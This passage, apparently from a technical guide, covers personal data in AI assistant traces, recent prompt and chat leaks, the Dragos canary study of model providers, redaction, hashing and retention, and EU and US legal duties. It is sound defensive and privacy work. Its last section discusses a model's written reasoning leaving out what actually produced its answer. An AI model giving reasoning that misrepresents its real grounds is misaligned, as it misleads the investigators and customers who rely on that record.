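The captured prompt that revealed the assistant's false sentence also included the customer's message and her order record, which anyone who opened the trace could read. Text the shop keeps for a later investigation is just as useful to a curious employee or a thief, and most ways of protecting it make it less useful to the investigator.

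### Where personal data enters a trace

OpenTelemetry attaches warnings about sensitive information to nearly every attribute that holds text. In the refund assistant's traces, personal data could arrive by several routes:

| Part of the trace | Personal data it might contain |
|---|---|
| Customer's message | Her name, her email address, or a card number that nobody asked for |
| Retrieval | A search query with her name in it, and an order record with her address |
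| Tool arguments and results | The account that should receive the refund, and the payment service's response |
| System instructions | Her purchase history, if the shop's template inserts it |
| Model's output | Any of these details, repeated in the reply |

The attribute for input messages holds the whole chat history that the software sent to the model, so each call repeats what came before. Suppose a customer writes five messages, and the assistant makes two model calls to answer each one. Her first message is in the input of all ten calls, her second is in eight, and so on:

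10 + 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 30

The shop now has thirty copies of five messages, spread over five traces because each message started a new one. If she typed her card number in the first message and the shop later deletes the first trace, eight copies of the number remain in the other four.

The records can contain personal data even when the shop doesn't store prompts. Cloudflare lets developers attach extra context to spans to make them easier to search, and warns them not to include credentials or anything a user typed. If a developer adds the customer's email address, the span stores it regardless of the prompt setting. The policy engine Open Policy Agent (OPA) can also log headers from the web request behind a decision, if developers list them. A header may contain a login token, which OPA's masking rules can't remove.

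Hidden reasoning is also easy to overlook. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that in 4.9 percent of 6,708 published agent sessions, the reasoning leaked at least one real sensitive item that ordinary cleaning of the visible text would have missed. If the shop gives traces to an outside researcher, it should remove all the reasoning blocks first.

### Copies that outlive the trace

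The assistant's software usually sends its spans to a collector, a program that gathers telemetry, can alter it, and passes it on. The collector may send the same spans to the shop's own storage and to a monitoring company, and both may make backups.

People also copy prompts by hand. An engineer who wants to prevent another false statement about the return window adds the prompt to a set of test cases, which the shop may run for years. A support worker pastes the conversation into a ticket and sends it to a colleague. When the shop deletes the trace after thirty days, both copies remain.

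The shop could avoid some of this without hindering the investigation much. A ticket can contain the trace's identifier instead of its text, so that a colleague needs permission to read the text. A test case must include an order delivered nine days earlier and a bare "deny", but not a real customer's address. An engineer can substitute an invented customer and then check that the assistant still makes the same mistake.

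The model provider also receives every prompt, and the shop can't delete the provider's copy. If the shop reaches the model through an intermediary, several companies may handle the text.

### Exposed logs and conversations

In January 2025, the cloud-security company Wiz took a few minutes to find a database that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left open to anyone on the internet, with no password. One table held more than a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January, with chat history and secret keys in plain text. The table had a column for span names, so at least some of the entries seem to have come from tracing.

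DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it. Wiz had deliberately looked at little more than a list of its contents, so its account doesn't establish how many people's chats were in the entries or whether anyone else had copied them. Fortune (2025) reports that the access included full control over database operations, so a visitor could probably have changed or deleted entries as well as read them. Anyone who later used those logs as evidence would have to consider that possibility.

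A year later, a researcher who goes by Harry gained access to the conversations stored by Chat & Ask AI, a phone app that passes messages to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The app's maker, Codeway, had misconfigured Firebase, Google's platform for building apps, so any outsider could get the same access as a logged-in user. Fox News' *Millions of AI chat messages exposed in app data leak* gives totals of roughly 300 million messages and more than 25 million users. These totals rest on Harry's own account, and he examined about a million of the messages.

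The Russian magazine Хакер reports in *Приватные чаты пользователей приложения Chat & Ask AI попали в открытый доступ* (2026) that Harry told Codeway about the fault on 20 January 2026 and that the company fixed it within hours. He also scanned 200 iPhone apps and found the same fault in 103. Some of the exposed messages were about suicide or drugs. Exposing such a message can do harm even if it contains no number or address that software would recognize as personal data.

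302.ai sells access to many models through one account. In 2026 it left an online storage folder public, and Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* counts 17.6 million files there, including more than 144,000 chat logs. The logs held prompts, replies, model names, token costs and times, much the same information that a model span records with content capture on. Some came from the customer-support chatbot of a sex doll manufacturer, whose customers may never have heard of 302.ai. According to TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*, the researchers found the folder in early August and saw it closed a month later. Cybernews had no evidence that criminals had taken the files, but nobody outside the company knows how long the folder had been open.

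### The Dragos experiment

DeepSeek, Codeway and 302.ai had each left stored text open to outsiders. The cybersecurity company Dragos tested what happens to prompts after a customer sends them. Between July and November 2026, its researchers sent nearly two million prompts through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies that host models. Each prompt contained a canary, which is bait such as a unique web link or a fake login credential. No legitimate program had a reason to use a canary, so any use of one meant that somebody had obtained the text of the prompt.

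The canaries revealed exposed data at three or more hosting companies, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. In the most serious case, thieves took a couple of hundred keys for Amazon's cloud service, tried some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests. The same machines handled real customers' prompts, which the thieves almost certainly copied too. Dragos also found that resellers could read and keep prompts through ordinary logging.

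Dragos sent some of the prompts with a "zero data retention" setting, which is supposed to prevent a provider from storing them. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* reports that someone still opened links from these prompts several days later. HD Moore, who led the research, said that a privacy setting binds only the first service that receives the prompt.

OpenRouter then removed three providers, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names them as Together AI, Phala and Novita. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* agrees that these companies published disclosures, but says that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has identified the providers OpenRouter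 removed.

ENTER.CO summarizes what each company said had happened:

- At Together AI, an AI coding agent exposed a credential on the code-sharing site GitHub, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts from June and July.
- At Phala, an attacker took over a server that was processing requests on 21 and 22 October, and may have had access until 8 November.
- Novita's routing was misconfigured from 28 May to 11 November, so some requests went to the model developer MiniMax.

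If Together AI had kept no samples, the outsider could not have downloaded them. Deleting stored prompts would not have stopped Phala's attacker, who controlled a machine while it was processing prompts, or corrected Novita's routing. In those two cases, the shop could have protected a card number only by keeping it out of the prompt. The shop's trace would have looked normal throughout, with a successful model call and a plausible token count.

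The experiment covered the companies reachable through one intermediary, and, as Techno-Science notes, it doesn't show that all AI providers disclose conversations. OpenRouter says nobody breached its own systems. It has removed 125 endpoints (the addresses to which it forwards requests) from its zero-retention list and plans to keep testing providers with canaries.

### Recording no text

Keeping prompts out of traces prevents the trace store from leaking them, and OpenTelemetry's conventions leave text out by default. A shop still has to check the software it uses. Cloudflare's documentation covers two agent frameworks, Think and Flue, with opposite defaults. Think stores no messages or tool data unless a developer turns this on, while Flue stores messages, system instructions, tool definitions, arguments and results unless a developer turns this off. If the shop moved its assistant from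 Think to Flue and changed nothing else, it would start storing its customers' conversations.

Leaving out all the text would cost the investigator the false sentence and everything in the prompt that might explain it.

Think has separate switches for messages and tool data, so the shop could record the tools' arguments and results without the conversation. That would document the refunds it paid, but not the proposed refund of 640 dollars, because the payment function never ran. The shop could instead record the amount, the verdict and the rule's name on its own policy span. Those three values explain the denial and, by themselves, reveal little about the customer.

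### Removing personal data before storage

An organization that keeps text can try to remove personal data before storing it. The collector is a convenient place to do this because spans from every program pass through it in the same format. Bhave's *OpenTelemetry GenAI* gives developers an example that uses an allowlist to delete every attribute whose name is not on a list of safe ones, then uses text patterns to replace anything shaped like an email address or a US social security number.

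Bhave's list includes model names and token counts but not messages, so no conversation would reach storage. Filtering by the list would also delete any attribute the shop had invented, including the rule name on the policy span. The investigator would lose the reason for the denial unless somebody had added the rule name to the list.

If the shop added the messages to the list to keep them, it would depend on the patterns to remove personal data. In the example, the pattern for email addresses searches only prompts, and the pattern for social security numbers searches only outputs, so the shop would store an email address unchanged if the assistant repeated it in a reply. Bhave advises developers to remove data at several points and to assume that each of these safeguards will fail at least once.

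Removing data is more reliable when the data has its own field. OPA can erase the "email" field from every decision it logs without having to recognize an email address. But if a customer types her email address into a message, the software has to find it in the surrounding text.

Even a good detector leaves a lot behind. Suppose that 3 percent of a million stored prompts contain an account number, and that a detector finds 95 percent of those numbers:

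1,000,000 × 0.03 = 30,000 prompts with an account number

30,000 × 0.05 = 1,500 prompts in which the number remains

The 95 percent detection rate is an assumption, and the shop would need to measure the rate on its own conversations. Customers put spaces in odd places, spell out digits or split a number between two messages, so a rate measured on tidy forms may be too high. If 3 percent of prompts contain an account number, staff would have to read more than 3,000 prompts to find 100 numbers. If the detector caught 95 of those 100, its true rate could plausibly be from 89 to 98 percent, which would leave between about 600 and 3,300 of the 30,000 numbers in the stored prompts.

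A detector can also remove too much. If it treated dates as personal data, it would delete the delivery date from the refund prompt, and the investigator could no longer see that the reply was false. If it mistook order numbers for account numbers, she could not find the order. Replacing each value with a labelled placeholder is better than deleting it, because she can still see that the prompt contained a date. Better still, the software could replace the delivery date with "nine days before this request", which keeps the information she needs to check the reply.

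Removing data from the trace doesn't remove it from the copy that the model's provider receives. *SlotGuard* (2026) describes a tool that replaces private values before they enter the transcript an agent sends to its provider. It handles passwords and keys, as well as file paths, email addresses and names that identify a person or project. The replacements keep the format of the originals, because an agent may fail if a file path no longer looks like one. If the refund assistant worked this way, the model would see a stand-in for the customer's account number, and the shop's software would have to restore the real number before paying the refund.

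The investigator's trace would then match what the model read, an advantage over redacting the trace alone. The protection is still incomplete. *SlotGuard* acknowledges that a replacement's format, the values near it and the surrounding text can all reveal something about the original. A thief who sees a label such as "database password" knows what kind of secret to look for.

Text can reveal who wrote it even after all names and numbers are removed. Risky Bulletin's *LLMs can deanonymize internet users based on their past comments* points to February 2026 research in which language models worked out who had written online comments. A customer who mentions her town, her job and an unusual purchase may be just as recognizable. The shop should therefore treat redacted conversations as personal data and restrict access to them too.

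### Replacing a number with its hash

An investigator often needs to know whether two requests concerned the same account, but not which account it was. The shop could replace each account number with its hash. The same number always produces the same hash, so she can still search for every request that involved the same account.

For short numbers, an ordinary hash gives very little protection. A nine-digit number has only a billion possible values. A thief with a copy of the traces can compute the hash of every one and see which match. On a machine that tests ten billion a second, this takes:

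1,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 0.1 seconds

One pass through all the values would reveal every account number in the store. The shop could add a different random value, called a salt, to each number before hashing it. If the salts were in the same store, the thief would have to repeat the search for each number, but 30,000 searches at a tenth of a second each would take only 50 minutes. The investigator could also no longer match requests from the same account, since its hash would be different each time.

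A keyed hash solves both problems by combining the account number with a secret key. The shop uses one key throughout, so equal account numbers still produce equal hashes. A thief without the key can't test a guess, because he doesn't know what hash it should produce. He can't try every key either, because a 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to search even at ten billion attempts a second.

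This protection depends on the shop keeping the key separately from the traces, because someone who steals both can run the tenth-of-a-second search again. Changing the key every month limits how many requests one stolen key exposes, but the investigator can then match requests across two months only if the shop has kept both keys and the original numbers.

The fault-injection tool built by Seyedghorban and colleagues can store a short preview of each prompt, message or set of tool arguments, along with an ordinary hash of the whole text. A thief would find it hard to recover a long prompt from its hash, because he would have to guess the exact wording. But the arguments of a refund call might be only an order number and an amount, and he could hash all the likely combinations until one matched. The preview needs protection as well, since people often begin a message with their name.

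An investigator can use such a hash to test a reconstruction of the prompt. If the shop still has the template, the order record and the passage about returns, she can assemble the prompt she thinks the model received, hash it and compare the two hashes. A match would confirm every character, but she would learn almost nothing from a mismatch, because an extra space changes the hash as completely as a missing passage does.

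Tamper-evident logs have the same problem when they keep a hash of text that the operator has since erased. If that text was only an account number, someone could recover it from an ordinary hash.

### Access, encryption and deletion

If the shop keeps its text in a separate store, engineers investigating delays can work from the spans alone. The shop can require a complaint number before anyone opens a conversation, and record who opened it. These rules suit the refund case, in which one person needs one prompt. They are more of an obstacle to someone comparing a thousand replies, because she needs permission to read a thousand customers' messages. The separate store also needs protection. The folder that 302.ai left public was a store of this kind, with conversations saved as files.

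Encryption makes text unreadable without a key. Many storage services encrypt their disks, which protects the data if someone steals the hardware. Disk encryption would not have protected DeepSeek's logs, because a database decrypts its entries for anyone whose queries it accepts, and DeepSeek's database accepted queries from anyone. If DeepSeek's software had encrypted the chats before logging them and kept the key elsewhere, Wiz would have seen unreadable text beside the span names.

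Encryption makes an investigator's work less convenient, because she has to decrypt conversations before she can search them for a phrase such as "return window". Card numbers have to be removed before encryption, since a collector can't find them in text it can't read. If the shop loses a key, it can no longer read the evidence encrypted with it. But a shop that gives each customer a separate key can erase a customer's messages from every backup at once by destroying her key. Decrypted copies in tickets and test sets would remain.

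Encryption would not have helped against Phala's attacker. A conventional model server has to process the prompt in readable form, so anyone who controls the server can read it.

Short retention limits how much a thief can find on any one day. DeepSeek's exposed entries went back about three weeks. If the company had deleted entries after seven days, and traffic had been steady, only about a third of them would have been exposed. Deletion does less to protect passwords and keys, which thieves can use quickly. The thieves in the Dragos experiment tried some of the stolen keys within hours.

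Cloudflare keeps traces for three days on its free plan and seven on its paid one. By the time the refund customer complained a week later, her trace would be gone on the free plan, and on the paid plan the shop might have only hours to find it. The shop could copy the traces of any customer who complains into a case file, which would then need its own deletion date. Data-protection law and court orders also affect how long the shop may keep such a file and when it must keep it.

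The shop can test these measures with the method Dragos used. Staff could send requests from an invented customer with a made-up account number and an unused login credential. If they later found the number in the trace store, the monitoring company's copy or a support ticket, they would know that redaction had missed it there. Any attempt to use the credential would reveal a theft, but it would prove little if nobody tried, since someone who reads customers' messages out of curiosity has no reason to try a password.

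### Saving text for selected requests

Bhave suggests recording the structure of every trace and adding the text only when a request is flagged. The shop's assistant software could hold the messages in memory until the request ends, then save them if the policy engine denied a payment or a guardrail blocked a message. This rule would have stored the refund prompt, because the software knew about the denial before it made the second model call.

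The reduction can be large. Suppose the shop receives a million prompts, saves the text of 3 percent of them, and runs the same detector on what it saves. If the saved prompts contain account numbers as often as the rest, then:

1,000,000 × 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.05 = 45

45 account numbers would remain in storage, compared with 1,500 if the shop had saved everything. The real number might be higher than 45, since customers who argue about a refused payment may be more likely to type their account number.

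Flagged requests are a poor basis for comparison, though. If the shop saves text only after denials, the investigator may find the passage about return windows in nearly every prompt that led to a false reply. To judge whether this matters, she also needs to know how often the passage was present when the reply was correct. The shop could save a small random share of its other requests for this purpose, and keep both the accurate and the false replies from the denials.

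Like tail sampling, the rule misses problems that nobody anticipated. If a customer complains the next day about a reply that triggered no denial and no guardrail, the shop can still look up which model answered her and how many tokens it used, but it has to rely on her account of what the assistant wrote.

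## What does the law require to be logged, deleted and explained?

The law limits the shop's choice of which records to save and for how long. The European Union's AI Act requires some companies to keep logs of their AI systems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how much personal data a company may keep and lets people see their data, have it erased and demand an explanation of some automated decisions. If the shop sells to customers in the EU, both laws can apply to it even when its offices are elsewhere.

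### Logging duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act's logging duties cover only the systems it classes as high-risk. Some of these are parts of regulated products such as medical devices. Annex III to the Act lists the others by use, and the National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. Three articles set out the duties:

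| Article | Who has the duty | What the duty is |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, which develops the system or puts its own name on it | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | The deployer, which uses the system in its work | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

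Article 12 lists log fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognizes people at a distance, for example by their faces. These logs must contain at least the start and end times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result, according to the copy of *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A trace already has the start and end times, but developers would have to add the rest as attributes.

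For every other high-risk system, Article 12 sets only the purposes of the logs. They must record events that help identify risks or substantial changes to the system, track its performance once it is on the market, and monitor its operation. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, translates these purposes into a log of every model run, with identifiers for the versions of the data behind it.

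Article 12 doesn't mention prompts, spans or sampling, so which records are enough depends on how a system can fail. If a hiring assistant misreads applicants' CVs, a log of durations and token counts would hardly help anyone discover it. Logging only one application in a hundred might not help much either.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that even logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough when people and AI systems work together. It attributes many serious failures to confusion about who was responsible or to oversight that nobody exercised. For example, a log could show that a supervisor approved a refund two seconds after the request arrived, but not whether she had read it. Article 12 does not apply yet, so no authority has enforced this reading or a narrower one.

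Software makers already advertise compliance with these articles. In *Traccia*, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) describe their own company's product, which adds hashes to OpenTelemetry traces and packages them as evidence for Articles 12, 19 and 26(6), among others. But the events a log must contain vary from system to system, so a general-purpose package can't determine them.

The six months in Articles 19 and 26(6) are a minimum, and a company must keep the logs longer if the system's purpose requires it. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26* both include an exception where other law, in particular data-protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. A company that kept its only logs of a high-risk system on Cloudflare's seven-day plan would fall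 short of the six-month minimum.

### Later dates and unfinished standards

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, postponed all three articles shortly before they were due to apply. For the uses in Annex III, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, it is now 2 August 2028. The European Union said this was because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

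Many existing systems may be exempt from the duties for longer. A high-risk system already on the market or in use before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether replacing the language model in an older system counts as a significant change.

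One of the unfinished standards, ISO/IEC 24970, covers AI system logging. It became a Draft International Standard in 2025, the stage at which national standards bodies vote and comment on the text. The draft can still change, so developers who build to it may have to revise their work. Even after international publication, the EU would have to list a European version of the standard in its Official Journal before a system that follows it is legally presumed to meet Article 12.

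### Is the refund assistant high-risk?

As described so far, the shop's assistant is not a high-risk system. Paying and refusing refunds is not among the uses in Annex III, and the assistant is not a safety component of a product. Articles 12, 19 and 26 will therefore not apply to it in 2027 either, so the shop can't cite their six-month minimum as a reason to keep every conversation that long.

A new feature or use could change this. If the assistant began to assess customers' creditworthiness before offering them payment by instalments, that part of it would fall under credit assessment. If the shop used the conversations to evaluate its support staff, the rules on employment could apply. Some systems that fall within a listed use are still not high-risk because they pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider that relies on this exception must document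 its assessment and show it to the authorities on request. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not, but the Commission warns that these are not exhaustive.

The AI Act does impose one duty that matters to the shop. Customers must be told that they are dealing with a chatbot, a rule that has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The rule does not require the conversation to be logged.

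### How the GDPR limits a trace

The GDPR applies to the refund assistant whether or not the system is high-risk, because its traces contain information about identifiable customers. The principle of purpose limitation requires a company to collect personal data for stated purposes and not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. If the shop stores conversations to investigate complaints, it can't assume it may also train a model on them.

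Data minimisation means limiting data to what the purpose needs. Advice on logging often favours recording more. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, written for heads of corporate security, recommends recording users' inputs, the system's outputs, the model's reasoning and every tool call. Much of this could help an investigator, but the shop would have to be able to say why it needs each item, and the chance that the text may be useful one day is a poor reason.

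Storage limitation means keeping data in identifiable form no longer than the purpose requires. The GDPR gives no number of days, so the shop has to choose a period and be able to defend it. *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, from datenschutz notizen, calls the AI Act's six months a "legal baseline" for retention schedules, but this can be true only for high-risk systems. Even for those, the minimum concerns how long a company keeps its logs, and minimisation still limits what personal data it puts in them. The Omnibus states that the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from two specific provisions.

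A customer also has the right to ask for a copy of the personal data the shop has stored about her, which would include her messages and the order record in a captured prompt. The shop normally has one month to respond, and it needs a way to find everywhere that data is stored, including later traces of the same conversation.

She can also ask the shop to erase her data, for instance when the shop no longer needs it. The shop may refuse to erase data that it needs to bring or defend a legal claim. TechTarget advises making compliance logs immutable, but if the shop did this with prompt text, it could not carry out a valid erasure request. It can avoid the conflict by protecting the decision record against changes and keeping the prompt text in a separate store that allows deletion.

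### A retention plan for the refund assistant

The shop needs its decision records for longer than its conversations. To defend a refusal two years later, it has to show the amount, the rule and the missing approval. It needs the conversation mainly to find out what the assistant told the customer, and a customer who received a false reply will usually complain within days or weeks. Suppose that customers can bring a claim for up to three years. The actual period depends on national law. A plan could then look like this:

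| Record | What it contains | How long the shop keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision record | Order number, amount, verdict, rule and revision, approval, time | Three years |
| Rules and templates | Old policy files, prompt templates and return-policy passages | As long as any decision record depends on them |
| Spans without text | Durations, model version, token counts | 90 days |
| Text after a denial or a blocked message | Prompt and reply | 30 days |
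| Text of 1 percent of other requests | Prompt and reply | 30 days |
| Complaint file | Copies of the records for one disputed request | Until nobody can bring a claim about it |

The old rules and templates contain no customer data, so the GDPR doesn't limit how long the shop keeps them. The shop needs them to repeat an old decision. The decision record also has to make sense by itself, because the policy span will be gone after 90 days.

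Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 requests a day and 3 percent end in a denial or a blocked message. The shop would save the text of those 30 requests and of about 10 others:

(30 + 10) × 30 days = 1,200 conversations in storage

1,000 × 182 days = 182,000 conversations, if it kept all text for six months

The refund customer complains after a week, so the shop still has her conversation. It copies the conversation into a complaint file and deletes the original on schedule. If she had waited forty days, the shop could still have told her that her refund failed because of the 500-dollar limit, but it would no longer have had the sentence about the return window. If she had asked for erasure without complaining, the shop could have deleted her text at once and kept the decision record, provided it needed the record for a possible claim.

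Thirty days is a guess, and the shop should check it. If nearly all its complaints arrive within two weeks, the last two weeks of storage would be hard to justify.

### When a court forbids deletion

The plan also needs a way to stop deletion, because a court can order a company to keep data that its own policy would delete. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and sought ChatGPT conversations as evidence. OpenAI normally deleted a conversation within 30 days of the user removing it. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 26 June.

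The order applied to ordinary ChatGPT accounts, but not to Enterprise and Edu accounts or to business customers who had agreed with OpenAI that it would store nothing. A further order on 9 October 2025 ended OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted conversations as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep most of what it had already preserved.

The dispute then turned to which conversations OpenAI had to hand over. The news organizations had asked for 120 million, and OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details. She declined to reconsider on 2 December, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. The judges thought conversations unrelated to the news articles could also be relevant,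 because OpenAI's fair use defence depended partly on how people use ChatGPT in general.

Users who followed OpenAI's instructions for deleting a conversation in June 2025 could reasonably have expected it to disappear. A short retention period protected only the text that OpenAI had deleted before the order. In the United States, a company must also preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, so the shop can't wait for a judge's order before suspending deletion. It should suspend deletion only for records relevant to the dispute.

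The GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers only obligations under EU or member state law, so a company subject to an American order may have to rely on the exception for legal claims instead.

Under the Omnibus, the EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, can also require a company to keep all data needed to assess whether it complies with the AI Act. This power covers systems that the Office supervises directly, mainly those whose maker also develops the underlying general-purpose model and those built into very large online platforms or search engines. The shop uses another company's model, so it would ordinarily deal with a national authority.

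### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Keeping the right records does not by itself give a customer an explanation. Under the GDPR, people have additional rights when software alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. They can ask for a person to intervene, state their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this phrase requires.

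A mobile phone operator refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy. The Austrian data-protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, and the agency replied that the logic was protected as a trade secret. The information it did provide contradicted the assessment, suggesting that CK's credit was very good. The agency had also told her that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight, but an Austrian court found that she could not understand from this how her score was produced.

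A Viennese court asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's answer included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores the agency had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that a company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the decision meets this standard. The complexity of its system doesn't excuse the company from explaining. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result.

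If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a national law can't automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The Court interprets EU law but doesn't settle the dispute, so the Viennese court had to apply the ruling to CK's case.

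### Would the refund trace be a sufficient explanation?

Whether the refund customer has this right is uncertain. She would have it only if software alone decided to deny the refund and losing 640 dollars affected her significantly. The Court reads the first condition broadly. In the earlier *SCHUFA* case of 2023, it treated a credit score as an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's commentary *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

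If the shop sent every denial over the limit to an employee with real authority to approve the request, software would not be deciding alone. But the assistant told the customer that the return window had closed, and nobody reviewed her request, so the automated refusal was in effect final.

If the right does apply, sending her the trace would not satisfy it. The trace's seven spans, with their durations and attributes, describe the steps in detail, and the Court considered that kind of description insufficient. Including the prompts would make the record longer and harder to read. The assistant's reply was short and clear, but it would also fail because it did not describe the rule the shop had applied.

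An employee could write a good explanation from the policy record:

> You asked for a refund of 640 dollars. Our system can pay up to 500 dollars without approval, and nobody had approved yours. It would have paid a request for 500 dollars or less. An employee can now review your request.

The third sentence answers the Court's question about how different data would have changed the result. The shop can work out that answer from the written rule. If a model had decided which refunds looked suspicious, the sentence would be much harder to write, because a trace doesn't show what in the text led to the model's decision. The shop would need other evidence to tell the customer what would have changed it.

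Even if the decision is outside Article 15(1)(h), the customer can ask for a copy of her personal data. She could then see the conversation and check whether the delivery date in her order record is right. The Court treats this ordinary right of access as the way to verify the data, and the right to an explanation as the way to understand how the software used them.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

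The AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the right applies when a company bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

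Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 does not require that software made the decision alone. It could therefore help someone whose loan application a bank employee refused after reading an AI system's assessment. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, as the European Commission's *Article 86* explains. The refund customer can't use it because the assistant is not high-risk.

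In the loan case, a trace could show what the system's assessment was and that the system produced it before the employee decided, but it would not show how much weight she gave it or whether she had other reasons she never entered into the system. The bank would have to ask her, preferably when she makes the decision, and record her answer.

It is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus kept that general date except for provisions with their own, and Article 86 has none. But the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027, so a company could argue that no system counts as high-risk before then. The exemption for older systems could narrow the right further.

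### Reasons for credit denials in the United States

American law has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but it has long had one for credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must state the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Citing internal policy or saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. For consumer credit, the lender generally has to keep the application and related records for 25 months after the notice.

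These rules do not cover the refund, since the customer is asking for her own money back. They would apply if the shop offered credit to its American customers. If a written rule refused credit to anyone with a monthly income below 1,500 dollars, the shop could take its reason for a refusal directly from that rule, and a policy span could record the rule and the applicant's income.

If a model assessed the whole application, the trace might contain only a score, which the shop could not give as the reason. The shop could have the model write a reason and store it on the span. But the official commentary to Regulation B requires the stated reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, so the shop would need evidence that the reason the model wrote was a factor in its assessment.

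## Does the model's recorded reasoning show why it answered as it did?

Many models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can leave out whatever produced the answer, even though it looks like the evidence a lender or a shop would need. In the refund case, for example, the second model call might have begun with a note that the order was past its return window. The model would have generated that note the same way it generated the false reply, so before an investigator accepts it as the explanation, she needs to know how often such notes omit what produced the answer.

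The way models produce text gives her some reason to trust the note and some reason to doubt it. A model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. The reasoning comes before the answer, so it can change the answer. But the prompt also comes before the answer, so the passage about return windows can affect the reply directly, even if it isn't mentioned in the reasoning.

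### Full text, a summary or a token count

What the investigator can read depends on the provider. If the second model call used 80 tokens for reasoning, there are three possibilities:

| What the provider returns | What the trace can hold | What she can learn |
|---|---|---|
| The full reasoning | All 80 tokens, with content capture on | Whether the text mentions the passage, the denial or the delivery date |
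| A summary | A line such as "Explaining a refused refund" | Roughly what the reasoning was about |
| Only a count | The number 80 | That the model reasoned briefly |

In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google returned summaries of the reasoning for their newest reasoning models, while DeepSeek returned the full text. A company that runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, also gets the full text. Providers can change this with each new model, so the shop has to check what its provider returns for the model version named on the span.

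A summary can lose what the investigator is looking for. Suppose the full reasoning mentions a real influence 70 percent of the time, and the summary keeps four-fifths of those mentions:

0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56

She would then see the influence in only 56 percent of cases. If the token count covers the original reasoning, she can at least compare it with the length of the summary. An eight-word summary of 80 tokens of reasoning leaves out most of the text, and an eight-word summary of 4,000 tokens gives little more than the topic.

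### Faithful, plausible and useful explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches what caused the output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes this from plausibility, which is whether people find an explanation coherent, and from utility, which is whether it helps them achieve their goals. An explanation can have one of these qualities without the others. A note that the return window has closed is plausible because shops often refuse refunds for that reason, and a busy employee might accept it without checking the delivery date.

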